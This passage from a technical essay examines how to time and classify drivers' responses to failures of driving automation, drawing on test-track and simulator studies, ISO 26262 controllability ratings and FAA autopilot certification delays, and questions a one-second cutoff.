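where $v$ is the speed, $n$ is the steering ratio (how far the steering wheel turns for each degree at the front wheels) and $L$ is the distance between the axles. With a ratio of 15 and a wheelbase of 2.8 metres, 2 degrees gives about 0.75 metres per second squared at 30 metres per second, but only 0.08 at 10 metres per second. After one second of holding the wheel there, the car has moved sideways by about 37 centimetres at the higher speed and 4 at the lower one. Tyre slip would reduce the first figure somewhat, but the difference is still large. On a motorway a 2-degree input is a real correction, and in a town it may do almost nothing. Gold and colleagues chose their limits for drivers at 120 km/h, so an analyst dealing with an urban crash should check what the input did to the car.

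Measured response time also depends on which control the analyst counts. In Gold and colleagues' group with five seconds' warning, the mean time to the first input was 2.06 seconds for braking and 2.27 for steering. With seven seconds' warning, the means were 3.10 and 3.65. Counting only steering would make these drivers seem 0.21 and 0.55 seconds slower, respectively, than counting only braking. Taking whichever input comes first avoids this, although the thresholds of 2 degrees for steering and 10% for braking leave out the accelerator, which a driver may need after phantom braking.

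### Eyes on the object, hands on the wheel

The best evidence against counting an early action as the response comes from a test-track study, *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018). Drivers supervised a car with highly reliable automation for 30 minutes behind a lead car, which then swerved out of the lane to reveal a stationary object, either a garbage bag or a balloon made to look like a car. The automation did not react to the object, and 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) hit it even though they were looking at it.

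The drivers had good reason to know that they might have to act. Sixteen had read written instructions, and the other 60 had received training on the system's limits that included objects in the lane as an example. Reminders appeared when drivers looked away too much. The object also came into view twice. Drivers could first see it from a crest about 11 seconds away, and then the lead car hid it until it was about 3 seconds, or 60 metres, away.

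In 2021, Pipkorn and colleagues, including two of the same Volvo researchers, examined what those drivers did second by second. Their paper uses the same 76 drivers and 21 crashes, so it cannot independently confirm the crash rate. (Victor and colleagues studied 106 drivers in total, but the other 30 were in an experiment where the car braked for the object by itself.) The later paper adds the timing of the surprise reaction, hands on the wheel, steering and braking, each counted back from the moment the car hit or passed the object.

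The drivers who crashed were generally later at every step except braking. None of them braked, and only 6 of the 55 drivers who avoided the object did. By one second before the object, all 55 had a hand on the wheel and had started to steer. Among the 21 who crashed, 14 had a hand on the wheel by the time of impact and 11 had started to steer. So at least three held the wheel but never turned it, and 11 turned it too late or too little.

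Eye position would have shown almost none of this, because all but one of the 76 drivers kept their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds. If a glance to the road counted as the response, nearly everyone, including most of those who crashed, would appear to have responded promptly.

Hand contact is no better a choice. In the second of the two experiments, 30 drivers had to keep their hands on the wheel and 30 did not. In the first group, 28 drivers already had a hand on the wheel 13.5 seconds before reaching the object, when they could not yet see it. Nine of the 30 crashed, so at least seven drivers hit the object even though their hand contact would count as an anticipatory response.

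Nor did the requirement make drivers steer sooner. The table gives the median times for this comparison and two others.

| Groups compared | Surprise reaction, seconds before the object | Steering, seconds before the object |
|---|---|---|
| Hands-on requirement: without / with | 7.62 / 7.46 | 1.58 / 1.31 |
| Trust in the automation: low / high | 7.34 / 7.57 | 1.91 / 1.10 |
| Object: car / garbage bag | 8.54 / 6.54 | No significant difference |

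With 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect of the requirement, but it showed no sign of a benefit. If anything, drivers with their hands on the wheel steered slightly later.

Even that small difference could affect a verdict. The object was fully visible about 2.5 seconds before the car reached it. Measured from then until the driver steered, the median response time was about 0.9 seconds without the requirement and about 1.2 seconds with it. Under a one-second cutoff, the first would count as immediate and the second as late, although the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant.

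The other two rows show why surprise is a poor substitute for action. Drivers who trusted the automation looked surprised at about the same time as those who did not, but they steered 0.8 seconds later. Drivers looked surprised by the car two seconds sooner than by the bag, but there was no detectable difference in when they steered. They may have looked surprised sooner because the car was bigger and easier to see.

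The researchers favour trust as the explanation for the delay. Pipkorn and colleagues report that 95% of the drivers who crashed said afterwards that they had expected the automation to act, and all of them belonged to the high-trust group. But the drivers rated their trust after the event, so the crash may have influenced their answers. Expecting the automation to act could still plausibly explain why someone would look straight at an object, hold the wheel and wait. Victor and colleagues conclude that engagement depends on understanding the need to act, and that watching the road and holding the wheel are not enough.

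In Pipkorn's later work, no driver crashed when the automation issued a takeover request before the same kind of event, which fits this explanation. The comparison is loose, though, because those drivers had been told they did not need to supervise, and the request put them back in manual control before they met the object.

The drivers in these experiments all worked for Volvo Cars, knew they were in a study and drove on a track with no other traffic, so 28% is not an estimate of how often supervising drivers would crash on real roads. The finding about hands also concerns only an object straight ahead. Pipkorn and colleagues say that holding the wheel may help when the car drifts or steers wrongly, because the driver may counter-steer by reflex. They cite an experiment by Llaneras, Cannon and Green in which requiring inattentive drivers to keep their hands on the wheel led to more successful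 interventions during a lane drift without warning. Even then, the counter-steering would be the evidence that the driver responded.

When judging lateness, the response should be the driver's first deliberate steering or pedal input, with the threshold stated, because that is when the driver first acts on the failure. Gaze and hand contact are best kept as evidence about why a driver was slow. They can show that the driver was looking elsewhere, or was looking but did not act, but they cannot show that the driver responded.

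The moment when the input became large enough to change the outcome is also worth reporting, if it can be found from the log. A driver can touch the wheel after 0.3 seconds, begin to turn it after 0.9 and still not turn it far enough to miss the object until 2 seconds have passed. The first two times show how promptly the driver reacted, but whether the car hits the object depends on the third. Wang and Zhou recorded a similar lag in braking on real roads. To mark when a car is slowing, an analyst could use the rule in *When Context Dominates*, which counts a deceleration once it exceeds 0.5 metres per second squared for at least a tenth of a second. Most studies, as Pipkorn observes, report only one response time, which could refer to any of these moments.

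## Sorting responses into anticipatory, immediate, late and missed

With $r$ for the response time and $c$ for the cutoff, the simplest coding rule is:

| Label | Condition |
|---|---|
| Anticipatory | $r < 0$ |
| Immediate | $0 \le r \le c$ |
| Late | $r > c$ |
| Missed | No driver action before the event ends |

The rule goes wrong for some drivers who act very close to the start point and for some who do nothing.

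### Actions too early to be reactions

Suppose a driver starts to steer 0.1 seconds after a drift becomes visible. The rule labels this immediate, but the drift cannot have caused it, because the driver has to see the movement, recognise it as a problem, choose an action and move. Even a person waiting in a laboratory with a finger on a button typically needs about 0.2 seconds to react to a light. Athletics officials similarly call a false start when a sprinter reacts within 0.1 seconds of the gun, because they assume nobody can react that quickly.

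Drivers take longer to respond than people whose finger is already resting on a button. In *The effects of driving with different levels of unreliable automation*, De Winter, Stanton and colleagues (2016) had 27 drivers make an emergency stop in a simulator when a red "stop" image appeared on the screen. On average, they first moved the brake pedal after 0.79 to 1.00 seconds, depending on which parts of the driving were automated. In the fastest condition the standard deviation was 0.13 seconds, so braking after 0.4 seconds would have been three standard deviations faster than average. Steering can start sooner than braking if the driver's hands are already on the wheel.

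Analysts usually separate anticipatory from immediate responses by setting a minimum plausible reaction time, $m$. An action counts as anticipatory if $r < m$ and as immediate if $m \le r \le c$. A minimum of 0.2 seconds for steering with the hands on the wheel, or 0.4 seconds for braking, seems defensible. These values are judgements, so the analyst should state them and report how many actions fell between zero and $m$. If many did, the clock probably started too late, after the drivers had already seen something.

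A minimum response time cannot exclude every coincidental takeover. A driver who was about to take over anyway may do so 0.5 seconds after a failure and appear to have reacted to it quickly.

### When doing nothing counts as a miss

A response counts as missed only if the driver needed to act and did not do so before the event ended. The analyst therefore has to define when the event ended, for example at the crash, at the lane departure or when the danger passed. In another part of the same experiment, the car ahead braked hard to a stop. Five drivers who controlled their own speed while the automation steered never braked, and neither did one manual driver. All six were more than 80 metres behind and avoided a collision without braking, so it would be a mistake to record a missed response for any of them.

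A miss is also hard to spot when the driver is using the controls for other reasons. Cabrall, Stapel and colleagues (2020), in *Redesigning Today's Driving Automation Toward Adaptive Backup Control*, looked for any change in steering or braking between the appearance of an obstacle and contact with it. This worked for drivers supervising automation, since their inputs were otherwise constant. It did not work for groups who did some or all of the driving themselves, because nobody could tell which inputs were meant for the obstacle.

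Experimenters handle these cases differently. In the University of Toronto thesis *Human Automation Coordination*, Hopkins (2019) coded drivers only as acting before or after a failure. The table compares that approach with those of four other simulator studies.

| Study | Actions before the start point | Actions after it | No action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopkins | Counted as "prior to failure" | One group, no cutoff | No separate category |
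| *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* | Negative times, described as proactive | Positive times, described as reactive, no cutoff | Dropped from the timing analysis |
| Cabrall and colleagues | Not counted | One group, no cutoff | Counted |
| De Winter and colleagues | Drivers could not override the automation | Times in seconds, no cutoff | Left out of the average brake times |
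| George and colleagues | No separate category | Times in seconds, no cutoff | No separate category |

None of the five sets a cutoff between immediate and late. To assign all four labels, an analyst needs each driver's response time, because a published average cannot be split into categories.

### What an early action can mean

An anticipatory response may not mean that the driver foresaw the failure. Hopkins tested this by comparing predictable and unpredictable failures. In the predictable failure, the lane-keeping system followed the edge line into a right-turn lane at an intersection. Drivers had learned in training that the system performed poorly where lane markings changed quickly, and a sign stood 184 metres before the intersection, about 8 seconds away at the 50 mph speed limit. In the unpredictable failure, the car veered to the right on a straight road for no visible reason.

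Every driver made some trips without a display. On the other trips, one group received a takeover request six seconds before the failure, while the other had a gauge that showed the automation's reliability falling and heard a beep at the same six-second mark. Drivers were supposed to keep their hands off the wheel while the lane keeping was on, so touching it was a sign of preparation. Taking over meant turning the wheel more than 5 degrees or pressing the lane-keeping button.

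| Failure and display | Hands on wheel beforehand | Took over beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable, no display (two groups) | 21% and 47% | 5% and 18% |
| Unpredictable, no display (two groups) | 6% and 0% | 0% and 0% |
| Predictable, takeover request | 95% | 37% |
| Unpredictable, takeover request | 100% | 41% |
| Predictable, reliability gauge | 100% | 94% |
| Unpredictable, reliability gauge | 94% | 82% |

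Without a display, more drivers prepared when the road provided a cue, but few of them took over before the failure. The anticipatory share therefore depends heavily on whether preparing counts as anticipatory or only taking over does. The gap between 21% and 47% may be due to chance, since each group had fewer than 20 drivers.

The cue could also change how the average driver is classified. Without a display, the two groups' mean takeover times were 1.20 and 1.22 seconds after an unpredictable failure on the straight road, but 0.82 and 0.26 seconds after a predictable one at the intersection. Under a one-second cutoff, the average driver would be late on the straight road and immediate at the intersection.

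Some drivers may have remembered the place instead of reading the cue. Hopkins used the same road for both drives with a given type of failure, and acknowledged that drivers might recognise where the failures happened. Memory alone probably had little effect, because the road was also repeated for the unpredictable failures and almost no drivers prepared for those. But this is a weak test, because the unpredictable failures happened on a straight road, which has fewer landmarks than an intersection. On real roads, a commuter whose car regularly drifts at the same exit may take over there out of habit, even on a day when the system would have worked.

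When drivers had a display, most of their early actions were responses to it. Drivers who received a takeover request took control an average of 0.65 seconds before the predictable failure, more than five seconds after the request. The average takeover was therefore anticipatory if timed from the failure, but not if timed from the request.

Early action can also come from general distrust. In the first of de Winter and colleagues' two experiments, a few drivers wrote that they shadowed the controls whether or not the automation was on, and the logs showed some of them braking or steering while it was driving. A driver whose foot is already on the brake when the automation switches off has a response time near or below zero, even without having foreseen that failure. Exclusion rules may also remove the most wary drivers from the data. Hopkins excluded drives in which the lane keeping had not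 been on for at least 20 seconds before the failure. This makes sense for studying supervision, but it would remove a driver who had switched the system off out of distrust half a minute before the failure.

Finally, some early actions are chance. If a driver takes over for unrelated reasons once every $\tau$ seconds on average, the probability of at least one takeover in a window of $w$ seconds is roughly

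$$P = 1 - e^{-w/\tau}$$

A driver who acts every five minutes on average, for reasons unrelated to the failure, has about a 3% chance of acting in the 10 seconds before it and an 18% chance of acting in the 60 seconds before it. Among 200 such drivers, about 7 would look anticipatory with a 10-second window and about 36 with a 60-second window. The rule therefore needs a limit on how early an action can come and still count as anticipatory.

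The best way to separate foresight from caution and chance is to watch the same drivers in a similar situation where nothing goes wrong. In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, drivers were more likely to brake or steer for harmless pedestrians when driving by hand than when supervising automation. Some of the early responses in manual driving were therefore probably caution around any pedestrian, which may still be good driving.

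If a share $p$ of drivers act early before a failure, and a share $f$ act at the same place when there is no failure, a rough estimate of the share who responded to something specific to the failure is

$$\frac{p - f}{1 - f}$$

If 20% of drivers act early before failures and 12% would have acted anyway, the estimate is about 9%. This assumes that the drivers who would have acted anyway are a random sample of all drivers.

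Researchers can also ask drivers whether they consciously anticipated a failure. Hopkins's final questionnaire included such questions, although the thesis does not analyse the answers.

Even when the cause of an early action is clear, the label can hide a large change in behaviour. In the hazard perception experiment, 48 drivers knew that the automation could not respond to hazards and that they had to do so themselves. The table gives the estimated mean time of their first relevant braking or steering action, measured from when the hazard developed.

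| Hazard | Driving by hand | Supervising, hands off |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian from the left | −0.58 s | 0.39 s |
| Pedestrian from the right | 0.02 s | 0.66 s |
| Oncoming car turning across the road | −1.64 s | −0.59 s |

Supervising drivers acted between 0.6 and 1.1 seconds later, yet no average in the table counts as late under a one-second cutoff. The average response to the oncoming car, which had its indicator on, is anticipatory in both conditions. Counting only the labels would miss most of the delay, so the response times need reporting as well.

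### Missed failures and the effect of repetition

Drivers are more likely to miss a failure when little seems to change. At two junctions in each drive, De Winter and colleagues had the automation slow the car to 11 km/h on the approach to a red light and then switch off 12 to 20 metres before the junction, leaving the driver roughly 4 to 6.5 seconds to stop. When the automation worked only around junctions, 10 of the 24 drivers ran at least one of the two lights, and two of them ran both. When it drove the whole way, 8 of the 24 ran a light. In manual driving, four drivers ran at least one light over the whole route.

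A slowly rolling car gives little sign that the automation has stopped working, which may be why so many drivers failed to stop. Some complained that the system gave no feedback about its status. The same drivers rarely failed to react when a pedestrian or a dog walked into the road. Each of the 24 drivers made four drives, and only one collision occurred in all.

The red-light counts do not separate missed responses from late ones, because a driver who braked too late also ran the light. An analyst would need the brake signal to tell them apart.

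Cabrall and colleagues give clearer counts of misses. Their drivers supervised a car for less than three minutes while doing a number-memory task on a laptop. The automation did not respond to a fallen tree after about one minute or a stalled motorcycle after about two, and it gave no warning.

| Group | No response to the tree | No response to the motorcycle |
|---|---|---|
| Hands off the wheel | 10 of 13 | 2 of 13 |
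| A hand on the wheel | 2 of 13 | 2 of 13 |

The drivers had about 5 seconds to respond to the tree and only 2 seconds for the motorcycle, but the hands-off group missed the motorcycle far less often. Cabrall and colleagues think these drivers had probably learned from the recent failure to anticipate another, and do not expect this on real roads, where hazards are rarer. The obstacles always came in the same order, so the drop may also be partly because the motorcycle was easier to notice. But learning probably explains a large part of it, since having less time should have made misses more common.

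The comparison between the two groups also changed with repetition. Having a hand on the wheel made a large difference at the tree, and chance would produce a gap that big in only about 1 in 200 experiments. It made no difference at the later event, the motorcycle. Pooling the two events would hide this change and suggest that holding the wheel gives a moderate benefit.

In George and colleagues' experiment, each driver completed eight automated trials of about 100 seconds, and the automation silently steered towards a motorcyclist in every one. Drivers knew beforehand that the system might cause collisions and that they had to intervene. To avoid learning effects, George and colleagues varied where the target motorcyclist appeared.

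Varying the position stops drivers from learning where the failure will happen, but they can still learn that every trial contains one and that it involves a motorcyclist. Each trial had two motorcyclists, only one of whom was in danger, so a driver who had worked this out needed to be ready at only two moments. This gives drivers a reason to anticipate the failure, but George and colleagues do not report how reaction times changed from trial to trial, and their results do not show whether drivers did anticipate it. Comparing how drivers steered near the two motorcyclists could help to settle this. If drivers increasingly pushed against the steering near both, they were probably becoming more cautious in general, but if they did so only near the one in danger, they were probably getting better at noticing the failure.

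Anticipation would also complicate the timing. George and colleagues started timing when the automation's steering torque began to change faster than a set rate. They stopped when the driver's torque conflicted with the automation's in one control mode, and when the driver gained authority over the steering in the other. A driver who expected a failure might already be pushing against the wheel when timing started, so the response would have no clear beginning.

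Repetition does not always make people act earlier. In the hazard perception experiment, each driver met 24 events, and the number of previous events made no detectable difference to most measures. But drivers became quicker to look at the oncoming car and less likely to react to the harmless pedestrian on the left, which suggests that they learned which events mattered.

Anyone using experimental results to judge a driver on a real road should look for the results of the first failure, because most real drivers have not just experienced another one. Few study designs keep those results free of the effects of earlier failures. Hopkins gave drivers a practice drive with both types of failure so that shock and confusion would not affect the main results. That is reasonable for comparing displays, but a driver's first failure on the road includes shock and confusion.

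### Analysing every driver

Averaging only the drivers who reacted after the failure can shrink or even reverse the difference between two groups. In a hypothetical experiment, ten drivers have a new display and ten do not. The event ends after 3 seconds, the cutoff is 1 second and the minimum plausible reaction time is 0.2 seconds.

| | With display | Without display |
|---|---|---|
| Response times (s) | −2.0, −1.5, −1.0, −0.5, 0.8, 0.9, 1.2, 1.4, 1.7 | 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.3 |
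| Anticipatory | 4 | 0 |
| Immediate | 2 | 4 |
| Late | 3 | 2 |
| Missed | 1 | 4 |
| Mean of immediate and late responses | 1.20 s | 0.90 s |
| Mean of all responses, including negative times | 0.11 s | 0.90 s |
| Mean with each miss counted as 3 s | 0.40 s | 1.74 s |
| Time by which half the drivers had acted | 0.8 s | 1.1 s |

Averaging only the immediate and late responses makes the display look harmful. That average leaves out four drivers whom the display prompted to act early, and four of the slowest drivers in the other group, who never acted. The category counts show both the early responses and the misses, so they are the best place to start. With small groups, an exact test on the counts is safer than a test on the means.

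Keeping negative times solves part of the problem, but a few very early takeovers can still make the average unrepresentative. In Hopkins's experiment, they brought the mean takeover time with a takeover request down to −0.65 seconds for predictable failures, although 63% of the drivers took over after the failure had begun. The signs also need checking. Hopkins writes in the methods chapter that hands-on times are positive when the hands reach the wheel before the failure, but the results make sense only if those times are negative.

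Counting each missed response as the longest possible response time keeps misses in the average. De Winter and colleagues did this for a button-pressing side task, scoring each miss or wrong press as 5 seconds. But the average then depends on the length of the response window. If the invented event had lasted 6 seconds instead of 3 and the drivers had done the same things, the means would have been 0.70 and 2.94 seconds instead of 0.40 and 1.74.

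Survival analysis avoids this by estimating the share of drivers who have not yet acted at each moment. Medical researchers use it to study how long patients live when some are still alive at the end of a trial. A driver who has not acted when observation stops is "censored", meaning that the response time is known only to be longer than the time observed. The standard estimate, called Kaplan–Meier, is

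$$S(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

where $d_i$ is the number of drivers who act at time $t_i$ and $n_i$ is the number who were still under observation and had not acted just before then.

When everyone is observed for the same length of time, this is just a count. It is more useful when some events end early. Suppose that, for one of the four drivers without a display who did nothing, the danger passed after 0.85 seconds because the vehicle ahead sped away, so that driver's observation was censored. After the responses at 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 seconds, 70% of the drivers had not acted. Six drivers were still under observation at 0.9 seconds, when one of them acted, so the estimate falls to $0.70 \times 5/6$, or 58%. Treating the censored driver as a miss would give 60%, and dropping that driver would give 56%. The estimate uses the 0.85 seconds of inaction without assuming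 that the driver would never have responded.

Survival methods usually count from zero, so negative times need an adjustment. The analyst can start everyone's clock 10 seconds before the failure and subtract the 10 seconds when reporting results. The hazard perception experiment had a similar restriction because its analysis used a statistical distribution that allows only positive values. The analysts converted the estimates back to the original scale.

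The Kaplan–Meier estimate also assumes that drivers leave observation for reasons unrelated to how soon they would have acted. A crash can break this assumption. If inattentive drivers also follow more closely, they crash and leave the data sooner, and the remaining drivers make the group look more responsive than it was. Comparing drivers with similar time budgets reduces the problem.

When fewer than half the drivers in a group respond, the group has no median response time. In Cabrall and colleagues' hands-off group, 10 of 13 drivers never responded to the fallen tree, so an average response time would describe only the other three.

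## The one-second guideline

For drivers, a one-second cutoff appears to be neither a finding about human reactions nor a rule from a safety standard. None of the five simulator studies compared above set a cutoff, and the definition of "timely" reactions in the main safety standard for car electronics includes no number of seconds. The best documented one-second figure comes from aviation, where test pilots deliberately wait a second before correcting a failed autopilot. That wait is a test of the aircraft, and it is timed from a later point than most driving researchers use.

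### "Timely" reactions on the road

Carmakers use ISO 26262, an international standard, to assess the danger from faults in a car's electronics. They rate each hazard on how badly it could injure someone, how often the car is in a situation where that could happen, and how easily the people involved could avoid the harm. *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (Becker, Yount and colleagues, 2018), a study for NHTSA, quotes the definition of this last rating, called controllability, which depends on "the timely reactions of the persons involved". The four classes are C0, "controllable in general", C1, "simply controllable", C2, "normally controllable", and C3, "difficult to control or uncontrollable".

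The class has a large effect on design even without a time limit. The three ratings combine into a safety level from A to D, and D requires the most rigorous engineering. For the worst injuries in the most common situations, C1 gives level B, C2 gives level C and C3 gives level D. Becker and colleagues rated a generic Level 2 lane-centring system twice, first assuming an engaged driver and then a disengaged one.

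| Hazard | Driver engaged | Driver not engaged |
|---|---|---|
| System steers too little and the car leaves its lane | B | D |
| System steers too much and the car leaves its lane | D | D |

A driver's attention does not change how bad a motorway crash would be or how often the car is on a motorway, so the jump from B to D in the first row must come from controllability. In the second row, level D is possible only with C3, so the analysts evidently thought that a car steering itself hard out of its lane would be difficult to control even for an attentive driver.

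Becker and colleagues cited a study of lane departure warnings in which disengaged drivers took about 0.7 seconds to steer after a sound or vibration. Other studies they cited suggested that a driver's attention takes about 10 seconds to return to the road. They used these figures to argue that a Level 2 driver may not always be able to take over at once, but did not set either as a limit. They also found no clear guidance in ISO 26262 on rating controllability for automated vehicles, particularly at Levels 4 and 5.

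In practice, the rating comes largely from expert judgement. Monkhouse, Habli and McDermid (2020), in *An Enhanced Vehicle Control Model for Assessing Highly Automated Driving Safety*, describe hazard analysis as desk work that involves "energetic discussions about probable driver controllability". They trace the idea of controllability to British guidelines for car software from the 1990s, and point out that it assumes the driver is always in the control loop and aware of the situation. The Vienna Convention, a road traffic treaty, rests on a similar assumption, since it requires every driver to be able to control the vehicle "at all times". This requirement is stricter than any time limit, but an investigator can't measure a driver's response against it.

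ISO 26262 also leaves out many of the silent failures that supervising drivers face. The standard, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), excludes the "nominal performance" of electronic systems, so it does not cover a camera that works as designed but misses a van. A companion document from 2019 covers such cases. According to Monkhouse and colleagues, it proposes the same scheme for rating risk, so the question of what counts as timely applies there too.

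Europe's code of practice for driver assistance has a similar goal, "full driver controllability". RESPONSE, a project funded by the European Commission, developed the code because manufacturers had no clear targets for how drivers should interact with these systems. Carmakers adopt it voluntarily. The work ran through three projects from 1998 to 2008, and EUCAR's *Code of Practice for the Development of Automated Driving Functions* (2022) continues it for higher levels of automation.

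Full controllability is an outcome, so a carmaker can test for it without timing anyone. Suppose 20 drivers face a simulated failure on a test track and all keep the car in its lane. If the true share of drivers who can do this is $p$, the chance of 20 successes is $p^{20}$, which is 5% when $p$ is 0.86. The carmaker can be 95% confident that at least 86% of comparable drivers would do the same. A driver who took 1.8 seconds to respond still counts as a success if the car stayed in its lane.

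The one-second cutoff for drivers is a convention. It is not absurd, because one second is close to an ordinary reaction time to an obvious signal, such as de Winter and colleagues' red "stop" image, but that image also made it clear what drivers had to do.

### One second in autopilot certification

In the United States, a manufacturer that wants to put an autopilot in a large passenger aircraft has to show that a malfunction will not endanger the aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) publishes advisory circulars that describe an acceptable way to show this, though manufacturers may propose another. The first circular on the subject was *Automatic Pilot Systems Approval* (1965).

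In climb, cruise and descent, test pilots had to wait three seconds after becoming aware of a failure before correcting it, but only one second in turns and on low approaches to the runway. During the failure and the recovery, the aircraft had to stay within its structural limits and set speeds and avoid any dangerous condition.

The FAA kept the three-second delay because past certification programmes had treated it as "an acceptable value". The circular contains no reaction-time measurements. The one-second delay has even less support, only a statement that it is reasonable if the pilot has recognised the malfunction.

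Earlier programmes had counted the three seconds from the aircraft's response to the failure, which engineers detected with an accelerometer or other instruments. Pilots in normal service do not have those instruments and find out about a failure because the aircraft leaves its path, the controls move strangely or a warning goes off. The FAA therefore still counted three seconds, but from the pilot's recognition of the failure. Since recognition comes after the aircraft has begun to respond, the aircraft now had to survive longer.

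On an instrument approach, the test went as follows:

1. The test crew introduced a fault equivalent to the worst effect of any single failure. They did this at critical points along the approach and for each axis of the aircraft's motion.
2. The pilot could know the purpose of the flight but not when the fault would come, and had to recognise it from the aircraft's behaviour, the controls or a warning.
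3. After indicating recognition, the pilot waited one second and then recovered by overpowering the autopilot or disconnecting it.
4. Engineers plotted how far the aircraft had dropped below its normal path.
5. They compared the worst drop with a sloping safety line that rises from just above the start of the runway. The altitude at which the drop just touched the line became the lowest at which pilots could use the autopilot.

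The test therefore led to a restriction on the autopilot, which the manufacturer published in the flight manual, rather than a judgment of the pilot.

The FAA's *Automatic Pilot System Approval* (1968) replaced the first circular and kept the delays and the reasoning. Its main changes concerned other matters, such as allowing manufacturers to go outside the earlier range of permitted acceleration if they could show that the structure would stay within its load limits.

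AC 25.1329-1C, a much longer circular, dates from 2014. The amended version, the FAA's *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2016), still has the old delays, all counted from recognition.

| Phase of flight | 1965 and 1968 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Climb, cruise and descent | 3 s | 3 s, and the same when holding |
| Turns and other manoeuvres | 1 s | 1 s |
| Instrument approach | 1 s | 1 s |
| Close to the ground | No delay for recoveries by sight near the autopilot's lowest permitted altitude | No delay in the final phase of landing, for example below 80 feet |

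The FAA's later circular explains the differences more fully, on the basis that reaction time depends on how attentive the pilot is, given the phase of flight and the pilot's duties. On an approach, the FAA assumes that the pilot is monitoring the aircraft carefully and will respond quickly. It allows no delay for a pilot who is already steering by hand through the autopilot.

The FAA also separates recognising a failure from reacting to it. For a sudden, violent failure, called a hardover, recognition should normally take at least one second, and a manufacturer that claims less has to justify it. For a slow failure, the manufacturer and the FAA agree on a sign that a pilot would notice, such as a certain deviation on an instrument. A slow sideways drift in cruise may go unrecognised "for a significant period of time" unless an alert draws attention to it.

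The European guidance, *Automatic-pilot System*, has the same delays of three seconds and one second. It places recognition at the moment when a pilot in ordinary service would see the need to act, which may be later than for a test pilot, who knows that something is about to go wrong. The British version also requires recognition to be set at least one second after the failure.

### An allowance for the aircraft

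In the aviation test, the pilot waits on purpose, so the test doesn't measure whether the pilot reacts within a second. If the aircraft gets into danger during the wait, the manufacturer has to change the autopilot or restrict its use. Research that uses a one-second cutoff instead measures the person's response time and counts anything longer than a second as too late.

The European limits on banking show how the allowance for the pilot's response constrains the design of an autopilot. The aircraft must not bank more than 60 degrees en route or 30 degrees on the final approach. Suppose the pilot takes one second to recognize a failure. En route, the pilot then waits three more seconds, and an autopilot that rolls the aircraft at a steady 15 degrees per second would reach the 60-degree limit in those four seconds. On the approach, the pilot responds after two seconds, by which time the same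 roll rate would reach the 30-degree limit. The manufacturer has to keep the roll rate below 15 degrees per second, with some extra margin because the aircraft goes on banking for a moment after the pilot responds.

The same approach could apply to a car. In the invented lane drift, the car started 60 centimetres from the line and moved towards it at 25 centimetres per second. With one second for recognition and one for reaction, it would move 50 centimetres and stay just inside the lane. With three seconds for reaction instead of one, it would move a metre and end up 40 centimetres over the line. An engineer who adopted the longer allowance would have to keep the drift below 15 centimetres per second, probably by limiting how sharply a faulty system can steer, or accept that drivers cannot be the safeguard. This calculation involves no judgement about any particular driver.

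Being cautious therefore means different things in design and in research. An engineer who is unsure how fast people react should choose a longer allowance, because the aircraft or car then has to be safe with slower people. A single allowance meant to protect nearly everyone should be longer than nearly all response times. A researcher who is unsure and picks a short cutoff to be strict will label more people late without making anything safer.

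Applying the one-second figure from aviation to driving also removes the time needed to notice the failure. A pilot on an approach who recognises a hardover after one second and responds one second later is consistent with the FAA's assumption, but would be a second late under a one-second cutoff counted from the failure.

### How long pilots take to notice

Noticing a failure can take far longer than reacting to it. *Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019) reviews research on people who monitor automation for faults, most of it about pilots. In one of the simulator experiments it covers, Beringer and Harris (1997) presented four kinds of malfunction to 24 pilots, who had between 290 and 10,000 flight hours.

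| Malfunction | Fastest to slowest pilot |
|---|---|
| Runaway roll servo, banking the aircraft at 12 to 15 degrees per second | 1.09 to 4.88 s |
| Runaway pitch, nose down | 3.6 to 15.8 s |
| Slow pitch failure, 0.2 degrees per second | 0.33 to 73.7 s |
| Slow drift of the attitude indicator | 12.7 to 263 s |

Gawron describes these as "first response and/or recognition times", so they may mix two measures. They presumably run from the start of the malfunction.

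The fastest pilot took slightly more than a second to respond to even the most obvious failure, so a one-second cutoff counted from the failure would label every pilot late. The slowest pilot took 4.88 seconds, which is longer than the four seconds in the en route calculation above. By then the aircraft would have banked by about 59 to 73 degrees if the roll rate had stayed the same. The comparison with the FAA's delays is rough, though, because this research was on small private aircraft and the circulars apply to airliners, where at least one pilot has to monitor the autopilot at all times.

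The only time under a second in the table is 0.33 seconds, for the slow pitch failure. At 0.2 degrees per second, the nose would have moved less than a tenth of a degree by then, so it is hard to believe that the pilot was reacting to that movement. The pilot may have been adjusting something else, but with a one-second cutoff and no minimum reaction time, this would count as the best response in the experiment.

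People sometimes miss an automation failure entirely. Vreuls and colleagues (1968) simulated autopilot failures on the final approach. In passive failures, the autopilot stopped controlling the aircraft, and pilots missed 39 of 216, or 18%. They missed only 5 of 216 failures in which the aircraft drifted at a quarter of a degree per second. Without a caution light, the average detection time was 15.68 seconds for passive failures and 7.15 seconds for drifts. These averages probably leave out the missed failures, and if so, they understate the difference. The passive failures resemble de Winter and colleagues' slowly rolling cars, whose automation had switched off before a red light.

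Some pilots also misidentified which axis had failed, and others disconnected the wrong one. A cutoff measures only speed, so these mistakes would pass if made quickly.

Reviews like Gawron's leave it unclear whether people detect failures more slowly when monitoring than when controlling by hand. In a series of experiments with a simple tracking task, Kessel and Wickens found that people detected failures faster when they were in control. Removing the joystick's resistance did not make detection worse, though Kessel and Wickens had thought that the feel of the joystick was helping. By contrast, Ephrath and Curry (1977) found that 15 professional pilots landing a simulator were slower to detect a failure in an axis they were controlling by hand. Gawron thinks that automatic control helps when the control task is complex and hurts when it is simple. Lane keeping on a motorway seems closer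 to the simple tracking task, though this is open to argument.

Parasuraman and colleagues (1996) found that people detected 70% of engine malfunctions when they did the monitoring task manually and less than 40% when they watched automation do it. People also caught fewer automation failures when the automation was more reliable. If the same is true in cars, improving a lane-centring system would make its drivers more likely to miss a fixed cutoff.

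### For and against a one-second cutoff

The strongest argument for the one-second guideline is that it needs very little information. An analyst with two timestamps can apply it without knowing the car's speed, its grip on the road or how other drivers behaved in the same situation. This makes it useful for sorting through thousands of logged takeovers and choosing which to examine by hand. The exact number hardly matters for that purpose, since the cutoff only decides which takeovers to examine first.

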